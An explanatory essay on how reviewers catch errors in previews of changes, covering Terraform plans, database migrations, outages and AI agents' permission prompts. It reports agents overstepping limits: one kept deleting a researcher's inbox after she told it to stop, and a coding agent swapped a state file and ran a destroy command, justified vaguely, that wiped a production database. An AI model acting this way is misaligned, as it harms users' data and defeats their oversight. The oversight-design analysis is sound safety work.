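# What reviewers catch in dry-run previews, and how to design previews of AI agent actions

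## What a preview is and what can be caught in one

A dry run works out what a change would do without carrying it out. Engineers use dry runs before they change servers or databases, because some of those changes can't be undone. A preview is whatever the reviewer sees of a pending change, whether or not a dry run produced it. It can be a list of planned operations, a marked-up text, an order on a hospital screen, or an AI agent's request for permission. The reviewer reads the preview and either allows the change or stops it.

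Suppose a firm keeps a separate database for each customer. One customer, Alder, has closed its account, so an engineer prepares a change to remove Alder's database. The last line of the preview shows one database to destroy. That line would look the same whether the change removed Alder's database or another customer's.

### What the reviewer sees

The firm's preview is an infrastructure plan made with Terraform, a HashiCorp tool that creates and alters servers, databases and networks to match a written configuration. Terraform's plan command lists the differences between the configuration and what exists, but does not carry out the changes, according to HashiCorp's reference page *terraform plan command*. In the sample output in HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, a plus sign marks each object to create and a minus sign marks each object to destroy. The words "known after apply" replace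 values that do not exist yet, and the last line counts the changes. For Alder the count would be 0 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.

A database migration is a script that changes the structure or contents of a database. If the firm kept all its customers in one shared database, removing Alder would be a migration, and the reviewer would see statements beginning DROP TABLE in SQL, the language programs use to query and alter databases. Flyway, a migration tool from Redgate, has a dry-run mode. Redgate's *Migration Command Dry Runs* explains that in this mode Flyway opens a read-only connection and writes to a file the statements it would have run. The software company GitLab gives its reviewers much more. Its *Database Review Guidelines* call for the output of both the migration and its reversal, the database's execution plan for each new query, and run times from a rehearsal on a clone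 of the database.

A code diff compares the old and new versions of a text, marking each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign. Terraform's configuration is text, so the removal of Alder's database can also appear in a diff, as a dozen deleted lines. The diff shows every change to the text, but it doesn't show that the deletion will destroy data once Terraform runs.

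A medication order names a patient, a drug, a dose, a route (such as by mouth or into a vein) and a schedule. In many hospitals, a pharmacist checks it before a nurse gives the drug. Nobody simulates the drug's effect on the patient, so the order is a preview without a dry run. The order most similar to the firm's plan would be one to stop one drug for one patient. It is just as short, and naming the wrong patient would be just as serious a mistake.

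An AI agent is a language model connected to tools with which it can run commands, edit files or send messages. Before some of these actions, the surrounding program pauses and displays a permission prompt, a request that a person allow or deny that one action. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. The person usually sees a command. If the firm's engineer had left the job to an agent, the prompt might have contained only `terraform apply tfplan`, with no mention of a database. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the script contains.

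Some agents also offer plan approval, in which a person accepts or rejects a proposed series of steps before the agent begins. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, observe that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a single tool call, while someone who sees every call may miss the important one among hundreds.

### Stated, inferable and absent errors

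Suppose the line about the database is a mistake. How hard it is to catch depends on where the evidence of the mistake lies.

An error is *stated* when comparing the preview with the original request is enough to reveal it. For example, the engineer meant to enlarge Alder's database, but the plan lists one database to destroy. HashiCorp's tutorial includes a harmless case in which a new value for a secret key forces Terraform to replace an object, and the count at the bottom of the plan changes to one to add and one to destroy. Anyone who expected a small edit can see from the count that the plan doesn't match.

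An error is *inferable* when the preview shows the detail that is wrong, but only a reader with outside knowledge can recognize the error. For example, the plan names database 0417, but the reader has to know that 0417 belongs to Birch, a customer in good standing. In Redgate's database example, a dry run prints a statement inserting the name XYZ, and only a reader who expected ABC would have reason to object.

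An error is *absent* when the preview does not contain the harmful effect. The standard example is how long a migration will lock a table, keeping other users out of it. In the PostgreSQL database, adding a column requires an exclusive lock. The blog post *ok sometimes you can lock tables* explains that the database holds this lock only briefly unless it has to rewrite the table, but that the statement may first have to wait for whatever else is using the table. The wait therefore depends on the traffic at that moment, while the SQL is the same whatever the traffic. GitLab's rehearsal on a clone recovers some of the missing information, though GitLab warns that run times on the clone and on the live site differ widely. Redgate's dry run has a more obvious gap, because for some items it logs a file name but not what the file would do.

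| Preview | Stated | Inferable | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure plan | One database to destroy, where the request was to enlarge it | The database belongs to another customer | Whether a usable backup exists |
| Database migration | A DROP TABLE in a script meant to add a column | A placeholder with the wrong value | How long the lock will last |
| Code diff | A deleted login check in a change described as cosmetic | A new discount rate that breaks a contract | Behaviour under heavy traffic |
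| Medication order | A drug that the allergy field on the same screen rules out | An order meant for the patient in the next bed | A drug the patient takes at home and nobody recorded |
| Permission prompt | A message to a recipient the user has just forbidden | A folder that looks disposable and is someone's only copy | What a script does when it runs |

A mistake's category depends as much on the preview as on the mistake itself. If the preview shows the customer's name and account status beside database 0417, the Birch error becomes a stated one. The category also depends on the reader, since Birch's account manager may recognize the number.

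*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between "local" violations by agents, which are evident from the proposed action itself, and "cumulative" ones, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the action to earlier steps. In the paper's example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. A reviewer who followed the earlier steps could infer the problem, but nothing in the final prompt shows it.

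Two other terms apply across these categories. A silent defect is a mistake that passes the visible checks and produces no warning. For example, Terraform would destroy Birch's database and report success. Overreach is an action an agent takes beyond its task, such as deleting a second database. A preview may state it, hint at it or omit it.

### The four steps from preview to prevention

For a preview to prevent harm, it must show the harmful effect, and the reviewer must then notice the effect, judge it to be wrong, and stop the change in time. The idea of tracing human failure link by link is an old one in computer security. Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, offered a systematic way to find the causes when people fail at security-critical tasks, along with the advice to keep people out of such tasks where possible. The four-step version has the advantage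 of simple arithmetic:

P(harm prevented) = P(shown) × P(noticed, if shown) × P(judged wrong, if noticed) × P(stopped in time, if judged wrong)

With values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is about 0.41. These values are illustrative and don't come from a study. Out of 1,000 harmful changes, the preview would show the harm in 900. Reviewers would notice it in 540, judge it wrong in 432, and stop about 410. The other 590 or so would go through, even though no step fails more than 40% of the time.

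Designers can gain more by improving some steps than others. Raising the last step from 0.95 to 1 would increase the total only to 0.43, while raising the chance of noticing from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase it to about 0.62. However careful the reviewer is, the total can't exceed 0.9, because a tenth of the harm never appears in the preview.

Each factor is conditional on the steps before it, so multiplying rates from separate studies can give the wrong answer. If every planted error in an experiment was visible on the screen, the experiment measured only the steps after the first. With the values above, it would find that reviewers stop 46% of errors (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95), which has to be multiplied by 0.9 to get the 41% for all harmful changes. A rate measured over all errors, visible or not, already includes the 0.9, so multiplying by it again would count the first step twice.

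Eye-tracking research on radiologists separates failing to notice something from misjudging it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes work by Kundel and Nodine on lung nodules that radiologists missed in chest X-rays. In about 30% of the errors, the reader's gaze never landed on the nodule. In about 25%, it landed there for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers counted as a failure to recognise anything. In the remaining 45%, the reader looked for longer and still reached the wrong decision. Gaze time is a rough proxy for recognition, and reading an X-ray is very different from reading SQL. The proportions also vary by task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports relatively few decision errors in lung screening with CT scans, and almost no search errors in one form of colon imaging. The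 distinction carries over to written previews even if the proportions do not, and it implies that highlighting a line helps only with the errors that people overlook.

A reviewer can correctly judge that an agent should be stopped and still fail to stop it in time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

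A stale preview can also lead a reviewer to stop the wrong action, or to approve the right one and get another. A preview is stale when it no longer matches what will run, because the system or the change has altered since the preview was made. HashiCorp warns that other changes made after a plan can give a configuration change a different effect from the one the plan showed. Terraform has a safeguard for plans saved to a file. According to the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, it compares the version of its records that the plan was based on with the latest version, and does not apply the plan if they differ.

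### Rates, and why approvals are not enough

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong or harmful changes that reviewers stop, out of all those they are shown. It is 41% in the worked example. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct changes that reviewers stop. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but also stops every correct change. Hossain and colleagues therefore report unsafe approvals and legitimate approvals together.

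The *base rate* is the share of previews that contain a real error. *Coverage* is the share of a change's harmful effects that appear in the preview. If each change has only one harmful effect, average coverage is the first factor in the chain.

An approval rate mixes several of these together. If b is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then

approval rate = 1 − bc − (1 − b)f

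When errors are rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how reviewers treat correct changes. Suppose two reviewers each check the same 1,000 previews, ten of which contain an error, and each rejects 30, for an approval rate of 97%. The first rejects all ten errors and 20 correct changes, for a catch rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 2%. The second rejects 30 correct changes and none of the errors, for a catch rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 3%.

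Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in the company's coding agent. The rate could be that high whether users review the prompts very well or not at all. Anthropic suspects that users approve prompts reflexively, and has separate evidence that supports this.

### Kinds of evidence and their limits

That separate evidence is an experiment with seeded errors, which are mistakes that researchers plant in a review to see whether anyone catches them. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one permission prompt in each with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. This is a real catch rate because the experimenters know how many errors they planted. But the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had something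 to lose, and Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for them.

Yan's experiment measured both how much overreach its 113 participants blocked and how many of the required actions went through. The participants supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which were overreach. The weakness is the high base rate, which was 39% here and 50% in the study by Hossain and colleagues. People who meet an error in every second or third prompt have good reason to keep looking, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger once violations are rare. Catch rates in such studies are therefore probably higher than in everyday review, though no one knows by how much.

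Field counts, such as Anthropic's 97%, come from ordinary work, including approvals, rejections, reviewers' comments, and changes that someone later reversed. The reviewers face errors at the real base rate and with real stakes. But usually nobody has gone through the approved changes and marked the wrong ones, so errors that reviewers missed are counted as successes.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 158 concerned confirmed harm and the rest demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. They list user review among the causes in 105 reports, or 36%. The rate at which reviews fail can't be calculated from this share, because most reviews never lead to a report.

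Incident reports can't establish a catch rate, which is the number of errors caught divided by the number caught plus the number missed, because they supply only some of the misses. When a reviewer spots the Birch database in the plan and rejects it, there is no incident to report. Zhong and colleagues trace 31 of their reports partly to prompts that gave too little information to judge. Thirty-one misses could come from 40 dangerous prompts, for a catch rate of 22.5%, or from 40,000, for a catch rate of 99.9%. Zhu and Cai apply the same caution to an Anthropic report on models that took unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing. They note that the report establishes that the failures occurred in those tests, but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

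The misses that become public are also a skewed sample. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user became aware of the harm, 83% of users noticed it immediately, so silent defects are presumably underrepresented. The counts can't be used to rank products either. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and OpenAI's Codex in 61, but the difference may reflect little more than how many people use each one and where they complain.

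Incident reports are much better for showing how a failure happens. In one of the 290, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because an unescaped tilde in a shell command stands for that directory. One such report is enough to show that the failure can happen, and it records the detail a reviewer would have had to spot.

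## Reading an infrastructure plan

Terraform produces a plan by comparing the configuration with the state and the real system. The state is Terraform's record of the objects it manages, and it links each name in the configuration to a real object in the cloud. People and other programs can change the real system without going through Terraform. A mistake in the configuration or the state, or a faulty reading of the real system, can produce a harmful plan.

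### How Terraform computes a plan

According to HashiCorp, Terraform starts by default with a refresh, in which it reads the real objects it already manages and updates its state to match them. It then compares the configuration with the refreshed state and proposes actions that would make the real objects match the configuration.

| In the configuration? | In the refreshed state? | Proposed action |
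|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Create |
| No | Yes | Destroy |
| Yes, with different values | Yes | Update in place, or destroy and recreate |
| No | No | None, even if the object exists |

If the state file is missing, Terraform treats every object as new and proposes to build the whole system again. An engineer can turn off the refresh to save time, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect. Even with the refresh on, Terraform can read only what its credentials allow. HashiCorp's *Running a Terraform code on HCP Terraform Enterprise* describes plans that proposed to create objects that already existed, because the login lacked permission to see them.

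Besides the plus and minus signs, a plan uses a tilde (`~`) for an object that Terraform will update in place and `-/+` for one that it will destroy and recreate. Some attributes can't be updated in place, and when one of them changes, Terraform prints "forces replacement" beside it. The summary line shows a replacement the same way as the removal of one object and the creation of an unrelated one.

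Terraform also leaves things out of the plan to keep it short or to protect secrets. It replaces unchanged attributes with a count of the hidden ones, and prints "(sensitive value)" in place of a password. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the new value that forces the replacement is secret, so the reader can see that it changed but not what it changed to.

According to HashiCorp's *resource instance change lifecycle*, "known after apply" can mean either that the cloud service will choose the value only when it carries out the change, or that the value depends on another one that is still unknown. A value marked this way may not change. The forum post *Best practices for handling "known after apply" plan verbosity in TPF resources* shows a plan in which an engineer modified one attribute of a database cluster, and several other settings also appeared as changing from their current values to "known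 after apply".

### Previews in CloudFormation and Kubernetes

In CloudFormation, Amazon Web Services' own tool for the same job, the preview is called a change set. AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* explains that a standard change set compares the new template with the previous one and ignores drift, which is any difference between the real system and its written description that arises when someone changes the system outside the tool. If an engineer blocks an attacker's address by hand during an emergency, a later deployment might remove the block, and a standard change set would give no warning. AWS now offers drift-aware change sets that also read the live system, though for some types of object they fall back on comparing templates.

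AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* warns that a change set doesn't guarantee a successful update. Some values also aren't determined until CloudFormation carries out the change, and the tool labels these "Dynamic", according to AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks*.

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, instead offers a server-side dry run, in which the real server validates the requested change, fills in defaults and returns the result without storing it. The design document, *KEP-576* (2018), promises a response "as close as possible" to the real one, but the server leaves some generated values empty, such as an object's unique identifier, because they would differ in the real run. The server rejects the dry run if the request would pass through an add-on check that doesn't support dry runs. Because the server stores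 nothing, the dry run can't show whether the new software would start and work properly.

### A rename that destroys a database

The firm from the earlier example has a database named 0417, which belongs to its customer Birch. An engineer who is tired of looking up the number changes the name to `birch`. Meanwhile, a cost-tracking program has attached a date label to 46 other databases. The labels are harmless, but they aren't in the configuration, so Terraform proposes to remove them. Part of the resulting plan, which is invented, looks like this:

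```
  # cloud_database.aspen will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "cloud_database" "aspen" {
      ~ tags = {
          - "cost-scan" = "2026-11-30" -> null
        }
        # (15 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

  # cloud_database.birch must be replaced
-/+ resource "cloud_database" "birch" {
      ~ id   = "db-7f3a" -> (known after apply)
      ~ name = "0417" -> "birch" # forces replacement
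        # (14 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 46 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The problem is in the line that ends in "forces replacement". This cloud service can't rename an existing database, so Terraform will delete 0417 and create a new database called `birch`. No line mentions the customer's data, so the reader has to know that a replacement database starts out empty.

In the full plan, the 46 label removals take up 368 lines and Birch's entry takes up seven. The summary includes one object to destroy, which should alarm anyone who expected a rename. But it has no information identifying the object, so the reader has to go back and find it among 46 similar entries.

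A rename can be even harder to spot when it affects only Terraform's label for an object. IBM's *Preventing Massive Re‑Creates Caused by for_each Key Drift in AzureRM VM Modules* describes configurations that generate these labels from other text, such as a machine's display name. If someone adds a step that removes hyphens, `app-01` becomes `app01`. Terraform treats the new label as a new object, so it plans to destroy one network interface and create another. The plan lists these as separate entries whose labels differ only by a hyphen. This can also happen to virtual machines and disks, during a change as minor as a tag update.

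IBM's remedy is a `moved` block, a few lines of configuration that link the old label and the new one to the same object. Terraform then corrects its state and leaves the object alone. A `moved` block wouldn't save Birch's database, because the engineer changed the name in the cloud service itself.

### Noise and drift

Terraform used to update its state during the refresh without telling users. From version 0.15.4, it listed every outside change it found under the heading "Objects have changed outside of Terraform", and users soon complained. In *How can I disable the "# resource.foo has been changed" output?*, bschaeffer posted a plan showing that a group of servers had grown from 5 to 29, as an automatically scaling group is meant to do. The plan ended with the statement that there was nothing to change. Another plan showed that a table had gone from 5,848 rows to 5,916. bschaeffer worried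 that telling colleagues to ignore such reports would teach them to ignore the ones that mattered. In *Objects have changed outside of Terraform*, a thread begun by cyrus-mc, another user expected to start skipping the whole section and to regret it one day.

A reply in the same thread set out the case for printing the changes. Terraform acts on what it finds during the refresh, so if it doesn't print those changes, it can propose an action without showing what prompted it. HashiCorp eventually compromised. Since version 1.2, according to IBM's *New Feature*, a plan reports outside changes only if they are relevant to something Terraform proposes to modify. That removes the row counts but wouldn't remove the 46 labels in Birch's plan, because those are proposed actions.

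The users in both threads were predicting how noise would affect them, and none of them measured it. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) tested a program that sorts drift by severity. Bhagvanthakur introduced 62 changes into a test system, of which 34 came from automatic scaling and only eight concerned security. Terraform's plan reported all 62 in a flat list. Showing only the top two of four severity levels cut the list to 17 and kept seven of the eight security changes. The paper reports this as 94%, but seven out of eight is 87.5%. The program had rated the eighth, a change to a cloud function's runtime version, one level below the cutoff.

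Bhagvanthakur chose the mix of changes himself, and the experiment had no human readers. It shows how much a filter can remove, but not whether people catch more mistakes in what is left. There appears to be no controlled study in which people read infrastructure plans that contain known errors, so nobody knows what share of errors reviewers catch, or how much that share falls as a plan gets longer. The best available evidence comes from organisations' accounts of their own outages.

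### What reviewers saw before four outages

Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring services, lost many of its load balancers on 18 February 2025. Load balancers distribute incoming traffic among servers, and their loss affected about a quarter of the company's cloud services for about 150 minutes. *How we responded to a 2+ hour partial outage in Grafana Cloud* (Grafana Labs, 2025) attributes the loss to an update to encryption settings. The update changed how Crossplane, a tool that manages cloud resources through Kubernetes, combined two sets of settings, which unexpectedly overrode a default value. This turned services with load balancers into a type that has none, so Kubernetes destroyed the load balancers.

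A qualified colleague had reviewed the code, but the harm came from what several other systems did with it. So the failure was probably at the first step of the chain, meaning that the preview didn't show the harmful effect. Grafana Labs later ran the same change through a tool it was developing to show the effect on the resources themselves, and got "a clear diff". By then the company knew what to look for, so this doesn't establish that a reviewer would have caught the problem beforehand. The engineers had also tested part of the change by hand and skipped the usual staged release.

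Reviewers at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, did have a dry run of the change that took 19 of its data centres offline on 21 June 2022. These data centres made up 4% of the network, but the outage affected half of all requests. The change was only meant to attach some informational labels to the routes that Cloudflare announces to other networks. *Cloudflare outage on June 21, 2022* (Strickx and Hartman, 2022) reports that the change ticket included the dry run and that multiple engineers reviewed the change.

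Strickx and Hartman show two diffs. One, from an ordinary router, only adds labels, which were harmless. The other, from the routers at the core of the 19 data centres, has similar additions, but above them it lists ten rules with an exclamation mark in front of each. In this format, the mark means that the rules have changed order. The router applies its rules from top to bottom, and the two rules that announced the data centres' internal addresses now came after one called REJECT-THE-REST, so the router rejected those addresses before it could announce them.

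Strickx and Hartman don't say which diff the reviewers saw. If the ticket contained only the ordinary router's diff, the error was absent from the preview, so even a careful reviewer would have missed it. If it contained the other diff, reviewers could have inferred the error from the new order on the screen, but only if they knew what the exclamation marks meant and worked out what the order would do. In that case, they either didn't notice the reordering or didn't recognize that it was wrong, and the account doesn't show which. Strickx and Hartman concede that at first glance the harmful change looks identical to the harmless one.

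Cloudflare had a similar problem on 22 January 2026, when it mistakenly announced other networks' routes from Miami for 25 minutes. The diff only deleted the same line in nine places, and Herdes and Strickx (2026) write in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* that it "looks innocent at a glance". But each deleted line had limited a rule to the addresses of one data centre, and without it the rule accepted every internal route. An automated system applied the change, and Herdes and Strickx don't mention a human reviewer.

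Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course provider DataTalks.Club, lost a production database on 26 February 2026 while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was running Terraform for him. He had recently changed computers and left the Terraform state file on the old one. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that the agent's plan proposed to create about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. He saw that this was wrong, but the preview partly failed because he had turned off the agent's permission prompts and it was already applying the plan. He stopped it after it had created some of the resources.

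In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev writes that he lost the database later that evening. The agent was deleting the duplicates one by one when he gave it an archive from the old computer. He didn't notice the agent unpack the archive and replace the current state file with the old one, which listed the real production system. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, saying this would be cleaner. Grigorev still thought only the duplicates would be deleted, so he let it go ahead. The command destroyed the database, the network and the load balancers behind the course platform, along with the automatic backups. AWS found a copy of the database that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

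The only preview Grigorev describes before the deletion is the agent's explanation, which named the command and gave a plausible reason for it. It didn't mention the production database, so the failure was at the first step. Terraform normally lists everything it is about to destroy and waits for someone to type "yes", but Grigorev's timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command, which skips the confirmation. Neither account mentions him reading the list. It would have included the production database, since Terraform was now working from the old state file. He had caught the earlier mistake because the list was far too long, and he might have caught this one too.

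In the fourth case, there may have been no reviewer. The UK Ministry of Justice's cloud team had paused automatic deployments for an extended period while it edited Terraform's state by hand. The ministry's *Incident on 2024-09-20* (2024) records that the team resumed deployments at 11:21. An unnoticed change in the queue ran automatically, and by 11:22 it had destroyed the settings that connected the platform to the internet. The team restored service at 11:33. The account doesn't record what any plan showed or whether anyone read one, so we can't tell which step failed. Even if someone had approved a plan before the pause, the team's edits to the state could have made it stale.

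### Stale plans and saved plan files

Running `terraform plan` by itself produces what HashiCorp calls a speculative plan, which Terraform can't later carry out. When someone runs `terraform apply`, Terraform computes a new plan and asks for approval. The new plan may differ from the one the team reviewed, so HashiCorp advises checking it too, but a person who has already read 370 lines may read less carefully the second time.

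Saving the plan to a file avoids this, because Terraform then performs only the actions listed in the file. *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* describes the two values Terraform uses to check whether a saved plan is stale. The *lineage* is an identifier that Terraform assigns when it first creates a state and keeps for all later versions. The *serial* is a number that goes up with each new version. Suppose the engineer saves a plan when the serial is 88, and a colleague then applies a different change, which raises it to 89. Terraform will not apply the engineer's plan, because both values must match exactly.

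This check might have helped Grigorev. If the agent had saved a plan to destroy the duplicates before it swapped the state files, the lineages would probably have differed, since one state began on the new computer and the other on the old one. Terraform would then have rejected the plan. But a plan made after the swap would have passed the check, and only a person reading it could have stopped the deletion.

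The check compares versions of Terraform's record, not of the live system. If someone resizes a database by hand after the engineer saves a plan, the serial stays at 88 and the check passes. Terraform skips the approval prompt when it applies a saved plan, so a person has to review the plan beforehand. The file isn't human-readable, so the reviewer has to print it with `terraform show`.

GitLab checks for drift by running a plan every day on a system that should need no changes. According to GitLab's *Terraform Broken Main*, any difference triggers an alert. Someone may have changed the system by hand, or Terraform may have applied only part of an approved change, or none of it. Fixing these differences early also helps the next reviewer, whose plan will then contain little besides the change under review.

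### Errors that appear only on apply

Some mistakes pass every check and appear only when the cloud service tries to carry out the change. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a configuration that refers to an outdated machine image, the template from which the cloud builds a new server. The syntax is correct, but the cloud can't build the server. If the engineer typed in the image's identifier directly, the plan repeats it, and an outdated identifier looks much like a current one.

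Vendors can make the preview catch some of these errors. AWS's *Validate stack deployments* lists six checks that CloudFormation runs when it creates a change set. Invalid properties and names already in use cause the change set to fail. Other problems, such as exceeding an account's limits or deleting a storage bucket that still contains files, produce only a warning. The bucket check gives the number of files, which also helps a reviewer judge how much the deletion would destroy. It doesn't detect access policies that might block the deletion. AWS says that passing all the checks doesn't guarantee that the deployment will succeed. Rehearsing the change on a copy of the system can expose more of these errors.

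A failed apply can leave the system worse off, because Terraform may already have carried out some of the actions. The risk is greatest with a replacement. If Terraform deletes Birch's old database and the cloud service then rejects the request to create the new one, the firm has neither.

The failure can also damage the state from which Terraform computes the next plan. In a support article, HashiCorp describes a run that failed partway through deleting and recreating an object. The object existed in the cloud afterwards, but the final state never reached HashiCorp's service, so Terraform's record no longer included it. Terraform would then plan to create the object again. HashiCorp recommends importing the existing object into the state, then running another plan to confirm that nothing is left to change.

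## Reviewing a database migration

Terraform works out the steps of a change from a description of the desired result. In a database migration, an engineer usually writes the steps, so the reviewer can read the statements that will run. The reviewer may also see a schema diff, which compares the structure of the database (its tables, columns and indexes) before and after the migration. GitLab asks its reviewers to check that this diff contains only the migration's changes. A migration can fail because of rows already in the tables or queries that other people are running, and neither the statements nor the diff shows these.

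### What the SQL shows and leaves out

Some mistakes are visible in the SQL. If the request was to drop the column `fax_number` and the script drops `tax_number`, anyone who has read the request can see the error. A missing index is harder to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something isn't there. An index lets the database find rows without reading the whole table, so if new code searches invoices by due date and that column has no index, each search may have to read every invoice. A reviewer can infer this by comparing the new query with the list of indexes.

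Reviewers can tell less from the SQL about how much work a statement will cause. The table below, based on the PostgreSQL manual's ALTER TABLE page, shows what PostgreSQL does with existing rows for five changes.

| Change | Effect on existing rows |
|---|---|
| Add a column with `DEFAULT now()` | None, because the database stores the value once for all of them |
| Add a column with `DEFAULT clock_timestamp()` | Rewrites the whole table and its indexes |
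| Change a column from `integer` to `bigint` | Rewrites the whole table and its indexes |
| Forbid empty values in a column | Normally reads every row, and fails if it finds an empty value |
| Drop a column | Hides the column's data and drops any index that uses it |

The first two changes differ only in the name of a function. `now()` gives a single time for the whole statement, while `clock_timestamp()` can give a different time for each row, so the database has to rewrite every row. Nobody would notice this on a test table with 200 rows, but on a large table the rewrite can take a long time and temporarily need up to twice the disk space. A reviewer therefore needs to know how PostgreSQL treats the function and how big the table is, and the size isn't in the SQL.

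The fourth change depends on the data. If one customer out of two million has no email address, a migration that makes the address compulsory will fail in production, even if it passed on a test database where every customer had one. For some constraints, PostgreSQL lets an engineer split the change in two. The first statement, marked NOT VALID, applies the rule only to new and updated rows. A later VALIDATE statement checks the old rows without blocking writes to the table. A reviewer can see whether the author split the change, but not whether any old rows break the rule.

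Dropping a column can also break an application that is still running. A firm with many servers usually updates them one at a time, so some still run the old code after the migration finishes. The code diff may show that the new version no longer uses the column, but the old version still queries it and gets an error. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* tells engineers to make the application ignore a column in one release and drop it in a later one. The current diff doesn't show whether an earlier release made the application ignore the column, so the reviewer has to check.

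### How one line can block a busy table

Suppose the firm from the earlier examples keeps all its customers' invoices in one large table, which receives 50 queries a second. An engineer wants to add a column for notes:

```
ALTER TABLE invoices ADD COLUMN note text;
```

This takes a few milliseconds on the test database because it doesn't rewrite the table or read its rows, but in production it could block every customer for seven minutes.

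The reason is the way PostgreSQL handles locks. A lock on a table stops other people from doing incompatible things to it at the same time. According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, an ordinary query that only reads a table takes the weakest lock, called ACCESS SHARE, and many queries can hold it at once. The exclusive lock needed to add a column, called ACCESS EXCLUSIVE, is incompatible with every other lock. PostgreSQL deals with conflicting requests in order of arrival, so the following can happen:

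1. At 12:00, an accountant starts a report that reads the whole invoices table and takes eight minutes. The report holds an ACCESS SHARE lock, and customers can use the table as normal.
2. At 12:01, the migration requests an ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock. It has to wait for the report to finish.
3. A moment later, a customer opens an invoice. This query is compatible with the report, but not with the migration's request, which is ahead of it in the queue. The query waits as well.
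4. Every later query on the table joins the queue. If the database accepts 100 connections, the waiting queries use them up in about two seconds, and then customers can't reach any other table either.
5. At 12:08, the report finishes. The migration gets its lock and adds the column, and the database starts to work through the queue.

Xata's *Schema changes and the Postgres lock queue* shows how to reproduce the wait with a query that does nothing for 30 seconds. On a PostgreSQL mailing list, Albe (2024) told a user who had run into the problem that the queue is supposed to work this way, and advised against running ALTER TABLE during long queries or transactions.

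The usual safeguard is the `lock_timeout` setting, which the slides *Anatomy of Table-Level Locks in PostgreSQL* recommend for changes to a table's structure. With a two-second timeout, the migration stops waiting for the lock at 12:01:02, the queue clears, and the engineer or a script tries again later. GitLab's migrations retry by default if they run inside a transaction (a group of statements that succeed or fail together). Reviewers can check the SQL for a timeout, even though they can't tell from it whether a long report will be running.

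A timeout limits only how long the migration waits for a lock. PostgreSQL normally keeps a lock until the end of the transaction, so a script that adds the column and then fills it in for every invoice could block the table for the whole operation. GitLab requires all the queries in a migration transaction to fit comfortably within a total of 15 seconds.

A migration may block a table that the engineer wasn't thinking about. In an incident at the payments company GoCardless (Sinjakli, 2015), engineers changed empty, unused tables. But the change added a foreign key, a rule that each value in one table must match a row in another, and the other table was in use. PostgreSQL tried to lock both tables, and other queries queued behind the lock request. Current versions use a weaker lock that allows reads but still blocks changes to the data. A reviewer could have inferred the problem, since the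 SQL for a foreign key names both tables, but there seems little reason to worry about a change to empty, unused tables.

### Rehearsal on a copy of production

GitLab began to rehearse migrations on a full copy of its production database because its existing checks kept missing failures. According to GitLab's *Database Testing*, reviewers relied on experience to recognize risky patterns in migrations, and automated tests used a very small database. The staging site, where GitLab tries out new versions, had less than 5% as much data as production in January 2021. Migrations often succeeded in staging and then failed in production, for example because a query took too long.

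The rehearsal uses a *thin clone*, a temporary copy made from a snapshot of the data. Creating one takes seconds, and changing it doesn't affect the original. An automated job creates the clone, runs the proposed migration on it, posts the results beside the code under review, and deletes the clone.

According to GitLab's *Database migration pipeline*, the results include how long each migration took, whether it succeeded and how much the database grew. They also list every query the migration ran, with its timings, how many times it ran and how many rows it changed. A warning at the top highlights errors and slow queries.

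The row count can expose a mistake that is easy to miss in the SQL. Suppose a migration is meant to delete Birch's 40 draft invoices, but its author forgot to restrict it to Birch. If the rehearsal reports 1,900,000 changed rows, a reviewer who knows the migration's purpose can see at once that something is wrong. The timings also let GitLab set firm limits. For example, if an index takes more than ten minutes to build on the clone, the engineer should postpone that step until the new code is deployed.

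The rehearsal has several blind spots:

- **Traffic.** The clone comes from a database that serves no customers, so nothing competes for locks. The one-line change to the invoices table would finish in milliseconds and look safe. GitLab's original design called for a report on dangerous locks, but the later description of the results doesn't include one. Even that report couldn't predict how long the migration would wait for a lock.
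- **Old application code.** The job runs the migration, not the servers that still use the previous version of the application.
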